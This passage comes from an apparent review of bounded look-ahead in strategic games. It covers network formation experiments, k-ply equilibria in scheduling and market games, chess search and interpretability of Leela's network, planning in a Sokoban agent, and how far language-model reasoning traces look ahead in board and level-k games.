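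Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016), in *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, tested experimentally whether people forming networks are myopic or perfectly farsighted, and found evidence against both assumptions. Networks that should have been stable under one of these assumptions did not emerge if people who looked a limited distance ahead had a reason to leave them. When several networks were pairwise stable, the outcome depended on how much foresight was needed to sustain each one, rather than on which was most efficient.

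A 2011 working paper by the same team, *Myopic or Farsighted?*, had described its results as support for farsighted stability. Both papers reject purely myopic behaviour, so that conclusion is better supported than any particular estimate of how far people looked ahead. When an experiment compares only the two extremes, researchers can easily mistake limited foresight for perfect foresight.

Theorists have since defined stability for horizons in between. *Limited Farsightedness in Priority-Based Matching* (2022) adapts a definition that Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch developed for networks to problems such as assigning pupils to schools. A horizon-L farsighted set is a group of outcomes that meets three conditions. First, the prospect of ending up no better off deters people from leaving the set. Second, people can reach the set from any other outcome through a series of improving paths,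 each at most L steps long. Third, no smaller group within the set meets the first two conditions. Such a set may contain several outcomes, so knowing L may not be enough to predict a single result.

### Whether deeper look-ahead is better for the group

Mirrokni and colleagues asked whether overall outcomes improve when all players look further ahead. In one of their examples, two firms in a market choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production is free. A one-ply firm maximises its profit given its rival's current output, and in equilibrium each firm produces 1/3.

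A two-ply firm also counts its profit after the rival's reply. If it produces q, it expects the rival to respond with (1 − q)/2. With the rival now producing r, it therefore maximises

q(1 − q − r) + q(1 − q)/2.

If both firms do this, each produces 3/8 in equilibrium. Total output rises by 12.5 per cent, and the combined benefit to buyers and firms rises by 5.5 per cent, as Mirrokni and colleagues report, but the firms' profits fall by about 16 per cent. Each firm produces more because it expects the rival to cut back to 5/16, but the rival also looks two plies ahead and stays at 3/8. Jehiel's equilibrium would exclude this mistake because it requires correct forecasts. Looking two plies ahead also gives the largest combined benefit of any depth in this example.

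Depth had a different effect in other settings. In the table, "bounded" means the worst equilibrium achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result, however many players there are.

| Setting | One ply | Deeper look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions for search advertising | can be arbitrarily poor | bounded at two plies |
| Traffic-like congestion | bounded | bounded at two plies |
| Basic-utility games, a type of resource sharing | bounded | can be arbitrarily poor at two plies |

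Mirrokni and colleagues also give a simple example in which players share the cost of a network, and deeper look-ahead leads them to cooperate without any coordination. These results are mostly worst-case, so they do not show how often more depth helps or harms in practice, but they do show that it does not always help.

Chen and Xu (2020), in *The curse of rationality in sequential scheduling games*, found an even clearer case of harm. The owners of several jobs choose machines one after another, and each wants their machine to finish as early as possible. The group's result is the time when the last machine finishes. The numbers below, in minutes, follow the same pattern as one of the paper's examples.

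| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Job 2 | 20 | 21 |
| Job 3 | 38 | 20 |

The best schedule puts jobs 1 and 2 on machine 1 and job 3 on machine 2, and finishes in 22 minutes. When the owners look one or two plies ahead, the schedule takes 40 minutes. The owner of job 1 picks machine 1, and the owner of job 2 picks machine 2 to finish at 21 minutes instead of 22, which leads the owner of job 3 to pick machine 1.

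With full foresight, the owner of job 1 anticipates this. The job would finish after 40 minutes on machine 1, so the owner chooses machine 2, where it finishes after 39. The other two jobs then both go to machine 1, which finishes after 58 minutes, so the owner of job 1 saves one minute but delays the group by 18.

The next table shows the longest time an equilibrium can take with n jobs, as a multiple of the best schedule's time. Chen and Xu count only the owners who choose later, so their k corresponds to a depth of k + 1 plies.

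| Look-ahead | Two machines | m machines |
|---|---|---|
| One ply | 2 | m |
| Two plies | 2 | at most proportional to m |
| k + 1 plies | at most proportional to k² | at most proportional to 2ᵏ × min(mk, n) |
| Full foresight | proportional to n | at most proportional to 2ⁿ |

With two machines, the harm from full foresight is certain, because the ratio grows with the number of jobs under full foresight but stays at 2 when owners look one or two plies ahead. The evidence for depths in between is weaker because those entries are upper limits. They do not prove that every extra ply makes the worst case worse, and once k² exceeds n, the limit is no better than the one for full foresight.

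Chen and Xu also considered owners who assume that everyone after them will pick the machine that runs their own job fastest. This assumption is often wrong, but the worst case is still the same as for one-ply owners: 2 with two machines and m with m machines. In the three-job example, these owners find the best schedule. The owner of job 2 expects job 3 to go to machine 2 whatever happens, so she keeps job 2 on machine 1.

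## Look-ahead in search programs and trained neural networks

The models described so far assume that a player looks ahead a given number of plies. For some AI agents, a modeller can check this number because a programmer wrote the look-ahead into the code. Other agents play well without any coded search, and researchers have had to examine their trained networks to find out whether they look ahead.

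### Searching until the clock runs out

Traditional chess programs use iterative deepening, described earlier, which restarts the search one ply deeper each time until the budget runs out. A program that went straight to ten plies might run out of time before examining most of its possible first moves.

Repeating the shallow searches adds little work in a game with many moves. With 35 moves per position, they add about 3 per cent to the work of the deepest search. But in the eight-item position, where a player has at most three moves, the four searches examine 141 positions in total, compared with 88 for a single four-ply search. The shallow searches also speed up the deeper ones, because alpha-beta search skips the most positions when it tries good moves first, and the previous search suggests which moves are good. With perfect ordering, an eight-ply chess search needs to score only about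 3 million of the roughly two trillion positions at that depth.

The stopping rule here is a fixed time budget, so the same program searches to different depths in different positions and on different computers. Many programs also use a convergence rule, stopping early if their choice has stayed the same over several searches.

### Extending the search in unsettled positions

A chess program with a nominal depth of ten plies rarely stops every line at ten. It uses quiescence search to extend unsettled lines, which reduces the horizon effect. At each extra ply, the player to move can accept the position's current score or try a capture, and the line ends when no capture improves the score. Programs may also add a ply after a check and search unpromising moves less deeply.

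Extending a search can change the move a program chooses as well as the depth it reaches. In the eight-item position, a player with a fixed depth of two has to guess. Suppose a program also searches two plies, but searches up to two more wherever four or fewer items remain. If it removes three items, every reply leaves four, three or two, so it extends all three lines and finds that it wins each one. It makes the right move after examining 54 positions instead of 88, even though three of its nine two-ply lines are not extended.

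Such a program has one rule for stopping each line and another for stopping the whole search. For a similar reason, chess programs often report both the nominal depth and the length of the longest line.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search replaces the depth limit with a budget of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The program adds that position, estimates its value, and updates the average value of every move on the way there.

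Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that uses a neural network to guide this search. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, one output of the network, the policy, gives each legal move a probability, and another predicts the result of the game. Moves with a higher probability or better predicted results receive more simulations, and Leela plays the move that received the most. AlphaZero, the program whose design Leela follows, sends each simulation to the move a with the largest

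Q(a) + cP(a)√N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value found so far, P(a) is the policy's probability, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that chose a, and c controls how widely the program explores. Suppose c is 1.5 and N is 100. A move with a probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.10 and 80 simulations scores 0.21. A move with a probability of 0.1, an average value of zero and four simulations scores 0.30, so it gets the next simulation although it looks worse.

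The network's prediction serves as the horizon value. In the program that *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes, this value is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both count as zero.

Because simulations concentrate on promising moves, some lines run much deeper than others. Suppose 70 per cent of the simulations at every position follow the favourite move. Out of 1,000 simulations, about 700 start with the favourite first move, 490 continue with the favourite reply, and about one is left after 19 plies. If a first move receives only ten simulations, its longest line is about seven plies. If the program instead spread its 1,000 simulations evenly over 35 moves per position, it would not finish the second ply.

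Such an agent searches some lines more deeply than others. An agent with a 19-ply main line can still miss a strong reply three plies away if the reply follows a move that the search rarely tries. To predict whether the agent will see a particular consequence, a modeller needs the search depth along the line leading to it, and an average over all lines may be misleading.

The search again stops after a fixed number of simulations or a fixed time. A program can safely stop early once too few simulations remain for the second most-simulated move to catch up with the first. This is the same idea as Bhardwaj and Chatterjee's sufficient segment, because the rest of the budget could not change the choice.

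### Looking for look-ahead inside a chess network

When Leela can evaluate only one position, it plays the move its policy rates highest. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that other chess networks also play with almost no coded search, at up to human master strength. Some choose a move in a single pass through the network, while others evaluate each position one ply away and pick the best. Their coded search depth is zero or one ply, but the networks may have learnt to look further ahead internally.

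Researchers test for look-ahead in a trained network in two ways. As the network processes a position, each layer produces numbers called activations. Researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to predict something such as a future move from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the network's choice changes.

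*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provided the first evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess network. It studied Leela's policy network without search, on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a single winning first move and a best line of at least three plies. Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

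For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the original position through Leela, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the player's piece would land on the third ply reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the changed square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

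The network also has a part that carries information from the third-ply square back to the square of the first move. Setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted the third ply with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

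This is strong evidence that the network looks three plies ahead in some positions (Jenner and colleagues call this two turns ahead). It does not show how far the network typically looks ahead, because the researchers chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead and that the network solved. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

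### How far the chess network reaches

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh plies. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low at the seventh ply, but still higher than on an untrained network. Replacing activations at the squares of these later moves also affected the first move. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

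The effect at a given distance from the end of a line varied greatly with the type of position. It was strong when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It was weak when the player instead captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The same pattern held at the third, fifth and seventh plies. A single figure for this network's depth would therefore hide these differences.

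Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third ply of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. This suggests that the network compares lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The difference matters for predicting moves mainly in unfamiliar positions, where learnt patterns might fail.

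The evidence on the opponent's replies is harder to interpret. Probes could read the replies from the activations, but disrupting the activations on the reply's squares had little direct effect when those squares differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from a different kind of network, which chooses a move by generating an image. Probes on that network predicted both the opponent's reply and the player's next move better than probes given the board and the correct first move. These probe results show what the network represents, but not whether its choice of move depends on it.

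### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can represent a winning line and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues examined which move Leela's chess network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favoured the right move at an intermediate layer but a wrong one at the final layer. About 46 per cent of these puzzles end in checkmate, and around half of those are mates in two.

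The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Probes predicted the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles it solved. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the single-number intervention in puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. In 29.9 per cent of these, the right move then lost first place, so this part of the look-ahead can determine which move the network ranks first.

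The proposed explanation is that the last layers favour safe play. When the activations were adjusted to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same method raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network failed some that it had solved before. The last layer still helps overall, since the network's playing strength falls from 2268 to 1670 Elo without it.

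Adding coded search also helps. In 97 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles, the network predicted a better result after the right move than after the move it chose. With a large enough search budget, Leela found the right moves. A modeller who knew only the network's internal depth would wrongly expect it to succeed without search, and one who knew only its moves would underestimate how far it can look ahead.

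*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler failure in a newer Leela network. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8 per cent and another move 35.8 per cent. The paper traces the error to the network giving too much weight to one pawn's defensive role. Short look-ahead cannot explain this mistake, because the checkmate was only one ply away.

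### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a grid with walls. It cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network for such tasks that has no coded search or model of the game. The network learns by trial and error, and repeats its internal computation several times, called ticks, before each action.

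In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a version with three layers and three ticks per action. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

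They then tested whether changing these plans would change the agent's behaviour, using 400 levels where it normally took the shorter of two routes. They altered the activations so that the plan avoided the short route and started along the longer one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the longer route, with the success rate for random changes of similar size in brackets.

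| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Route of a box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

These results are more useful for prediction than changes in probability, because the agent carried out a different plan over a whole level.

The plans can extend dozens of steps ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read the plan directly from particular groups of activations, without a probe. Some of these groups predicted moves up to ten steps ahead, and others predicted later moves, up to the end of the level. Erasing what these groups had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved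 by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other groups reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

Fifty steps in Sokoban are not comparable to 50 plies in chess. Sokoban has no opponent whose replies the agent must consider, and pushing a box along a corridor can take many steps but involve only one real decision. The network also builds its routes from both ends, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so it can represent the last pushes before it has worked out the middle ones. Some people in the maze experiment similarly clicked the final circles first.

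Taufeeque and colleagues also found that targets and obstacles produce negative activations that stop a route from extending past them. This stopping rule for a single route depends on the layout of the level rather than a number of steps, though the network's limited computation still restricts how far a route can reach. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

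### The effect of more thinking time

When Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the plans they read from its activations became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage as it began to represent plans. In the 2024 study, extra time also made the agent less greedy, so it was slower to put the first boxes on targets but solved levels that it had otherwise failed.

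The agent sometimes gains this time by moving back and forth before it starts pushing boxes. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, so the pacing is worthwhile only if the extra computation improves the plan enough to make up for the lost reward. Training may therefore have taught the agent something like the value of computation, although some of the pacing could be accidental, according to the 2024 study. The chess network cannot gain extra computation in a single pass, because it uses the same 15 layers for every position, however difficult.

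The number of layers is also a poor guide to look-ahead depth. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that Sokoban agents that carry activations over from one step to the next did best with two to four layers per step, while agents that start afresh each step benefited from more. An agent that keeps an unfinished plan can continue it on the next step, so its total planning may go well beyond what it can compute before one action.

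A modeller can record the length of every line of moves that a search program examines, then run the program again with a different time limit. Estimates of a trained network's depth apply only to the positions and thinking time that researchers tested. An estimate from chess puzzles with forced replies may be too high for quiet positions, and one from a Sokoban agent that had to act immediately may be too low for the same agent when it can gain thinking time by pacing.

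## Look-ahead in large language model agents

A large language model writes its output one short piece of text, or token, at a time, without a programmed search algorithm. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text is called a reasoning trace. In a game, the trace often lists possible moves and the replies to them, so researchers can reconstruct a search tree from it without examining the network's activations. The tree contains the moves the model wrote about, but it doesn't show which of them affected the model's choice.

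### The search trees that models write

Chen and colleagues held a four-in-a-row tournament on the same four-by-nine board that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people. Each of 27 language models played every other model four times, for 1,404 games in total. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, return only summaries of their reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, which are versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS. They produced 9,696 reasoning traces.

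GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. The moves the language model considered making are at depth one, the opponent's replies to them are at depth two, and so on. A person also converted 140 of the traces. The person's tree and GPT-5's had the same maximum depth for 98.6 per cent of these traces and were identical for 75 per cent.

The average maximum depth in the models' traces was 1.78 plies, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. About 70 per cent of the moves in the hand-transcribed trees were candidates for the model's own next move, so the models mostly compared candidates and wrote out few long sequences of moves. The estimates for people are four to six plies, but the comparison is only rough because van Opheusden and colleagues inferred the human depths from players' moves, whereas Chen and colleagues counted what the models wrote.

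Language models that wrote larger search trees won more games. Breadth, the number of candidate moves considered, predicted the win rate with depth held constant (p = 0.0025), but depth did not predict it with breadth held constant (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence that depth has no effect, because there were few models to compare and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

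### Predicting moves from the trees

To find out which parts of a tree affect the choice, Chen and colleagues compared four ways of predicting the move. All four score a position s with the same kind of function:

h(s) = w₀[c(own) − c(opp)] + Σ wᵢ[C_own nᵢ(own) − C_opp nᵢ(opp)].

Here c measures how close a side's pieces are to the centre, and nᵢ counts patterns of four kinds: connected pairs, unconnected pairs, threes and fours. A pattern counts only if the other side has not blocked it. The factor C scales the patterns of the side about to move, and the other side's factor is 1. The researchers fitted C and the weights w separately for each language model.

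The four predictors differ in how they get the value V of a candidate move from these scores:

- The full-tree model scores the last position of every line in the trace and works backwards, taking the largest value where the language model is to move and the smallest where its opponent is.
- The myopic model scores only the position directly after each candidate move, so V(s) = h(s).
- The discount model mixes the two. At a position where the opponent is to move, V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min V(s′), where s′ runs over the next positions in the trace. It uses the maximum where the language model is to move. With γ = 0 this is the myopic model, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree model.
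- The no-tree model ignores the trace and scores the position after every legal move.

The probability of choosing a move is then e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all the moves considered. This is the quantal response rule, with λ absorbed into the weights.

Suppose a trace contains moves A and B, which lead to positions scoring 2 and 1. It lists two replies to A, scoring −3 and 1, and two replies to B, scoring 0 and 2. A third legal move, missing from the trace, would score 1.5.

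| Model | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −3 | 0 | 5% |
| Discount, γ = 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 65% |
| Myopic | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| No-tree | 2 | 1 | 51% |

The full-tree model predicts B because the trace contains a strong reply to A. The myopic model leaves out that reply and predicts A. The no-tree model also gives A the highest probability, but it gives the unmentioned move 31 per cent.

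The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data (Llama had too little). When their predictions differed, the myopic model was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree model on 512. In the discount model, the fitted γ was close to zero for every language model. The no-tree model did worse than the myopic model, so it helps to know which moves a language model considered, especially when it considered only a few.

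Chen and colleagues checked whether the result came from their method. They simulated players who used the full tree, and the fitting procedure correctly identified them in all 13 cases. They also repeated the analysis with a more general scoring function, which counts every combination of pieces in each possible line of four. The myopic model still fitted better than the full-tree model for every language model. However, γ was no longer close to zero for three of them: 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, 0.44 for the same model at medium effort and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Deeper lines may therefore have had some influence on these models.

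Good defensive play by these language models is not necessarily a sign of deeper look-ahead, because a myopic model can also avoid an immediate loss. If the opponent has three in a row after the language model's move and can still complete the four, the opponent wins on the next ply. A myopic model whose scoring function heavily penalises such threes avoids this loss without looking at the reply, just as a player in the nine-item game can avoid a losing position by recognising it. The language models whose fitted C gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

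### Cutting the trace

Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three language models to test whether the text causes the choice of move. Another language model labelled each paragraph by its purpose, the candidate move it concerned and the depth of the moves it mentioned. The researchers then removed some paragraphs and had the original model choose a move directly after the edited trace. The table shows how often the move changed for each model.

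| Edit | Paragraphs about the chosen move | Paragraphs about the most discussed rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the final decision and everything about the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs that mention only candidate moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also put back paragraphs about the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

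Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1 per cent of moves. The trace therefore affects the choice, but restoring the shallowest paragraphs recovers nearly all of the effect, and restoring the deeper ones adds at most 2.1 percentage points.

This experiment tests what the model needs to read just before it moves, and is weaker evidence about how the model formed its opinion of the move. After analysing several replies, the model might write that a square looks strong, without naming any other square. That sentence would count as shallow and go back into the trace, even if its conclusion came from the deeper analysis. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove the deeper analysis as the model writes it, and let the model write the rest without it.

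The myopic model's better fit is evidence against this alternative, because moves that took account of the deeper lines should have matched the full-tree model more often. Together, the two results are good evidence that the deeper lines had little influence on these models' choices in this game.

### Why deeper lines might have little effect

Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations, which may all be partly true. The first is that the network cannot reliably carry values back through a tree whose parts are scattered across a long text. The second is that training taught the models other ways to choose, such as reacting to the most obvious threat. The third is that a model that often mispredicts deeper lines can choose better by ignoring them.

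There is some evidence that the lines of play language models write out are unreliable. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined plans for Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with hidden cards. Over 47 per cent of the planning steps were unsupported, because the model assumed something about the opponent's hand and then reversed the assumption without new evidence. A player is right to ignore such a line. But four-in-a-row has no hidden information, so the lines models write for it may be more accurate.

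The explanations have different implications for future models. If the network cannot carry values back through a tree, longer traces will not help much, but training that rewards using deeper lines might. If models ignore deeper lines because they predict them inaccurately, look-ahead should lengthen as their predictions improve. The tournament results do not distinguish between these explanations.

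Chen and colleagues also note that language models tend to be insensitive to how much computation they use. A model may therefore have little reason to stop writing out lines that it then ignores, whereas a person who did so would be wasting effort. The length of a trace is therefore poor evidence that the model weighed the value of further thought against the computation required.

The study covers only one game and only language models whose full traces were available. It doesn't include any model released since mid-2026, and newer models may use their traces differently.

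### Ten levels of reasoning with one ply of look-ahead

Language models can reach high reasoning levels in games that need no look-ahead beyond the current move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro in four games in which everyone moves at once. The games are designed so that correct reasoning at each level from 1 to 10 leads to a different choice.

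In one game, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly two points less than the other gets a bonus of 24 points, and one who asks for exactly one point less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66 and so on, down to 50 at level 10.

In some trials, the language model read a description of how its opponent reasons. In others, it saw only 30 of the opponent's past choices, which included random errors, and had to infer the opponent's level. The table shows how often the models made the correct choice, averaged over the ten levels. The last column is for the trials where the past choices had the fewest errors.

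| Game | Opponent described, Sonnet 4.6 | Opponent described, other three models | Opponent inferred, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 points | 49.0% | 88.5–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54.0% | 87.5–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49.0% | 83.5–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five players in a ring | 41.1% | 71.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |

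When the target was above level 4, Sonnet 4.6 worked out each best response correctly but usually stopped one level short. Between 91 and 100 per cent of its choices were within one level of the target. The models' accuracy depended far more on the game when they had to infer the opponent's level. The same model could follow nine or ten steps of reasoning from a description but almost always fail to infer the right number of steps from an opponent's past play.

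These levels can be high even when look-ahead is shallow, because the two require very different calculations. In the game above, reasoning to level 10 means starting at 70 and subtracting two ten times. Each step produces one number, which the model can write down and use in the next step. Looking ten plies ahead in four-in-a-row means searching a tree with about 900 trillion sequences of moves (from an empty board, ignoring games that end early). This involves judging the positions at the end and carrying their values back to the current position. Even a program that cuts most of the branches has to compare alternatives at every ply.

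The description of the opponent also specifies how far to reason. In a sequential game, by contrast, the model has to choose how many plies to look ahead. A high score on Zhang and Sarkar's test is therefore good evidence only that a model can carry out a chain of best responses.

### More reasoning effort

Many language models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write before answering. In the four-in-a-row tournament, GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium. Since the network was the same, the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement. But its choices did not depend more on deeper lines. With the more general scoring function, γ was lower at high effort than at medium, but two estimates from one model are weak evidence that the influence of depth fell. Higher effort may help mainly because the model considers more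 candidate moves.

High effort is also not enough for good play in larger games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, at high effort where the provider offered that setting. All three optimally played Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from one of several piles. A short calculation on the pile sizes identifies the winning moves, so a player who knows the pattern needs only one ply of look-ahead, as in the race to 100.

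In Connect Four, the same three models each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random, but none of ten against a Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations per move. They made only about ten moves on average before the game ended, whereas perfect play by both sides lasts until move 41. With ten games per model, the true win rate against the tree search could still be as high as 28 per cent. The losses are also not evidence of how far ahead the models look, because a player who misreads the board or misjudges positions can lose quickly at any look-ahead depth.

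Memorised strategies could make a model appear to look further ahead than it does, so Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe in tests of six smaller models. In one version, which has the same game tree as tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88.0 to 78.5 per cent and GPT-OSS's from 90.1 to 77.9 per cent, but the other four models still chose an optimal move at least 97 per cent of the time. Their good play therefore didn't depend on seeing the familiar board, though they often recognised the game and may then have recalled a strategy for it.

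### Added search and simulation

Developers can add look-ahead to a language model by running it inside a larger program. In one common design, a tree search explores future positions while the language model proposes moves or evaluates positions. Chen, Wang and colleagues cite *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, by Schultz and colleagues (2025), as an example of combining search with language models. When the search is written in the program's code, a modeller can record its depth as for a chess program, but still needs to know whether the language model can override the search.

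Chen, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of guiding a language model in three small games with hidden information or simultaneous moves: Leduc Hold'em, the bluffing game Liar's Dice and the bidding game Goofspiel. One method, ReTA, makes the model look ahead recursively. Another gives it the move probabilities from a near-equilibrium strategy as a starting point. Their own system, SAGE, combines this starting point with estimates of the opponent's style and lessons from earlier games. The table shows average payoffs against six types of opponent.

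| Method | Tokens per game of Liar's Dice | Liar's Dice | Leduc Hold'em | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 3,265 | 0.217 | 0.778 | 1.444 |
| Recursive look-ahead (ReTA) | 109,464 | 0.286 | 0.383 | 0.800 |
| Equilibrium starting point | 6,251 | 0.394 | 0.953 | 1.411 |
| SAGE | 10,837 | 0.494 | 1.139 | 2.744 |

In Liar's Dice, ReTA used over 30 times as many tokens as the language model alone, mostly for planning. It won more often than the model alone in all three games (58.1 per cent of the time in Leduc Hold'em, for example, compared with 45.8), but its average payoff improved in only one. A poker player can win more often and still earn less if the wins are small and the losses large. Whether the added look-ahead helped therefore depends on whether the agent is trying to maximise its win rate or its average payoff.

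The equilibrium starting point took much less computation because another program had already worked through the game. Rather like a good horizon value, it gives the language model the results of a long calculation. When Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced this starting point with a coded Monte Carlo search in Leduc Hold'em, SAGE's payoff fell from 1.139 to 0.842, still slightly above the language model alone. In their tests with Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, SAGE improved on the plain model at every size.

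In other systems, the language model consults a simulator before it acts. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that simulate four Atari games. A second language model then chose each action after seeing a preview of where every available action would lead. Each preview repeats one action for 8 or 16 frames, so the agent can see many frames ahead but compares only single actions. Dong and colleagues say that this is not a multi-step planner. The games have no strategic opponent, so the number of frames cannot be converted into plies.

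The researchers chose the preview length that gave the most accurate predictions for each game. Even so, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the simulator predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action only 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for an earlier method. A Qwen3-Coder model chose the actions in the main comparison. To predict what such an agent will do, a modeller needs to know what errors the simulator makes as well as how far ahead it looks, because the agent may act on a false preview.

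### Centipede games, bargaining and repeated games

Several studies have tested language models in games with several moves or rounds, but most were not designed to measure look-ahead depth. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models without reasoning traces in a six-step centipede game. The sum starts at 40 and grows by 40 at each step, and a player who takes gets three-quarters of it. If both players always pass, they get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. Backward induction predicts taking at the first step in both versions.

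GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time at most steps. This is consistent with backward induction, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed a comprehension test on the game less than 23 per cent of the time. As in the human experiments, taking at once is also weak evidence of how far ahead a player looks, even if the player understands the rules.

GPT-5.1 provides better evidence. It always passed in the version where the last pass led to equal shares, but in the version where the last pass led to nothing, it became much more likely to take in the second half. The versions differed only in that final payoff, which was two plies away at the fifth step and three at the fourth. The model's choices at those steps apparently depended on that payoff, although it wrote no reasoning. Most of the other models played similarly in both versions. They may not have looked as far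 as the end, or they may have done so and correctly expected the last player to take in either case.

Preferences also affect these results. When Saponara and colleagues told the models to care more about the other player, the models generally became less likely to take. Changing the instructions can therefore change a model's move without changing how far it looks ahead.

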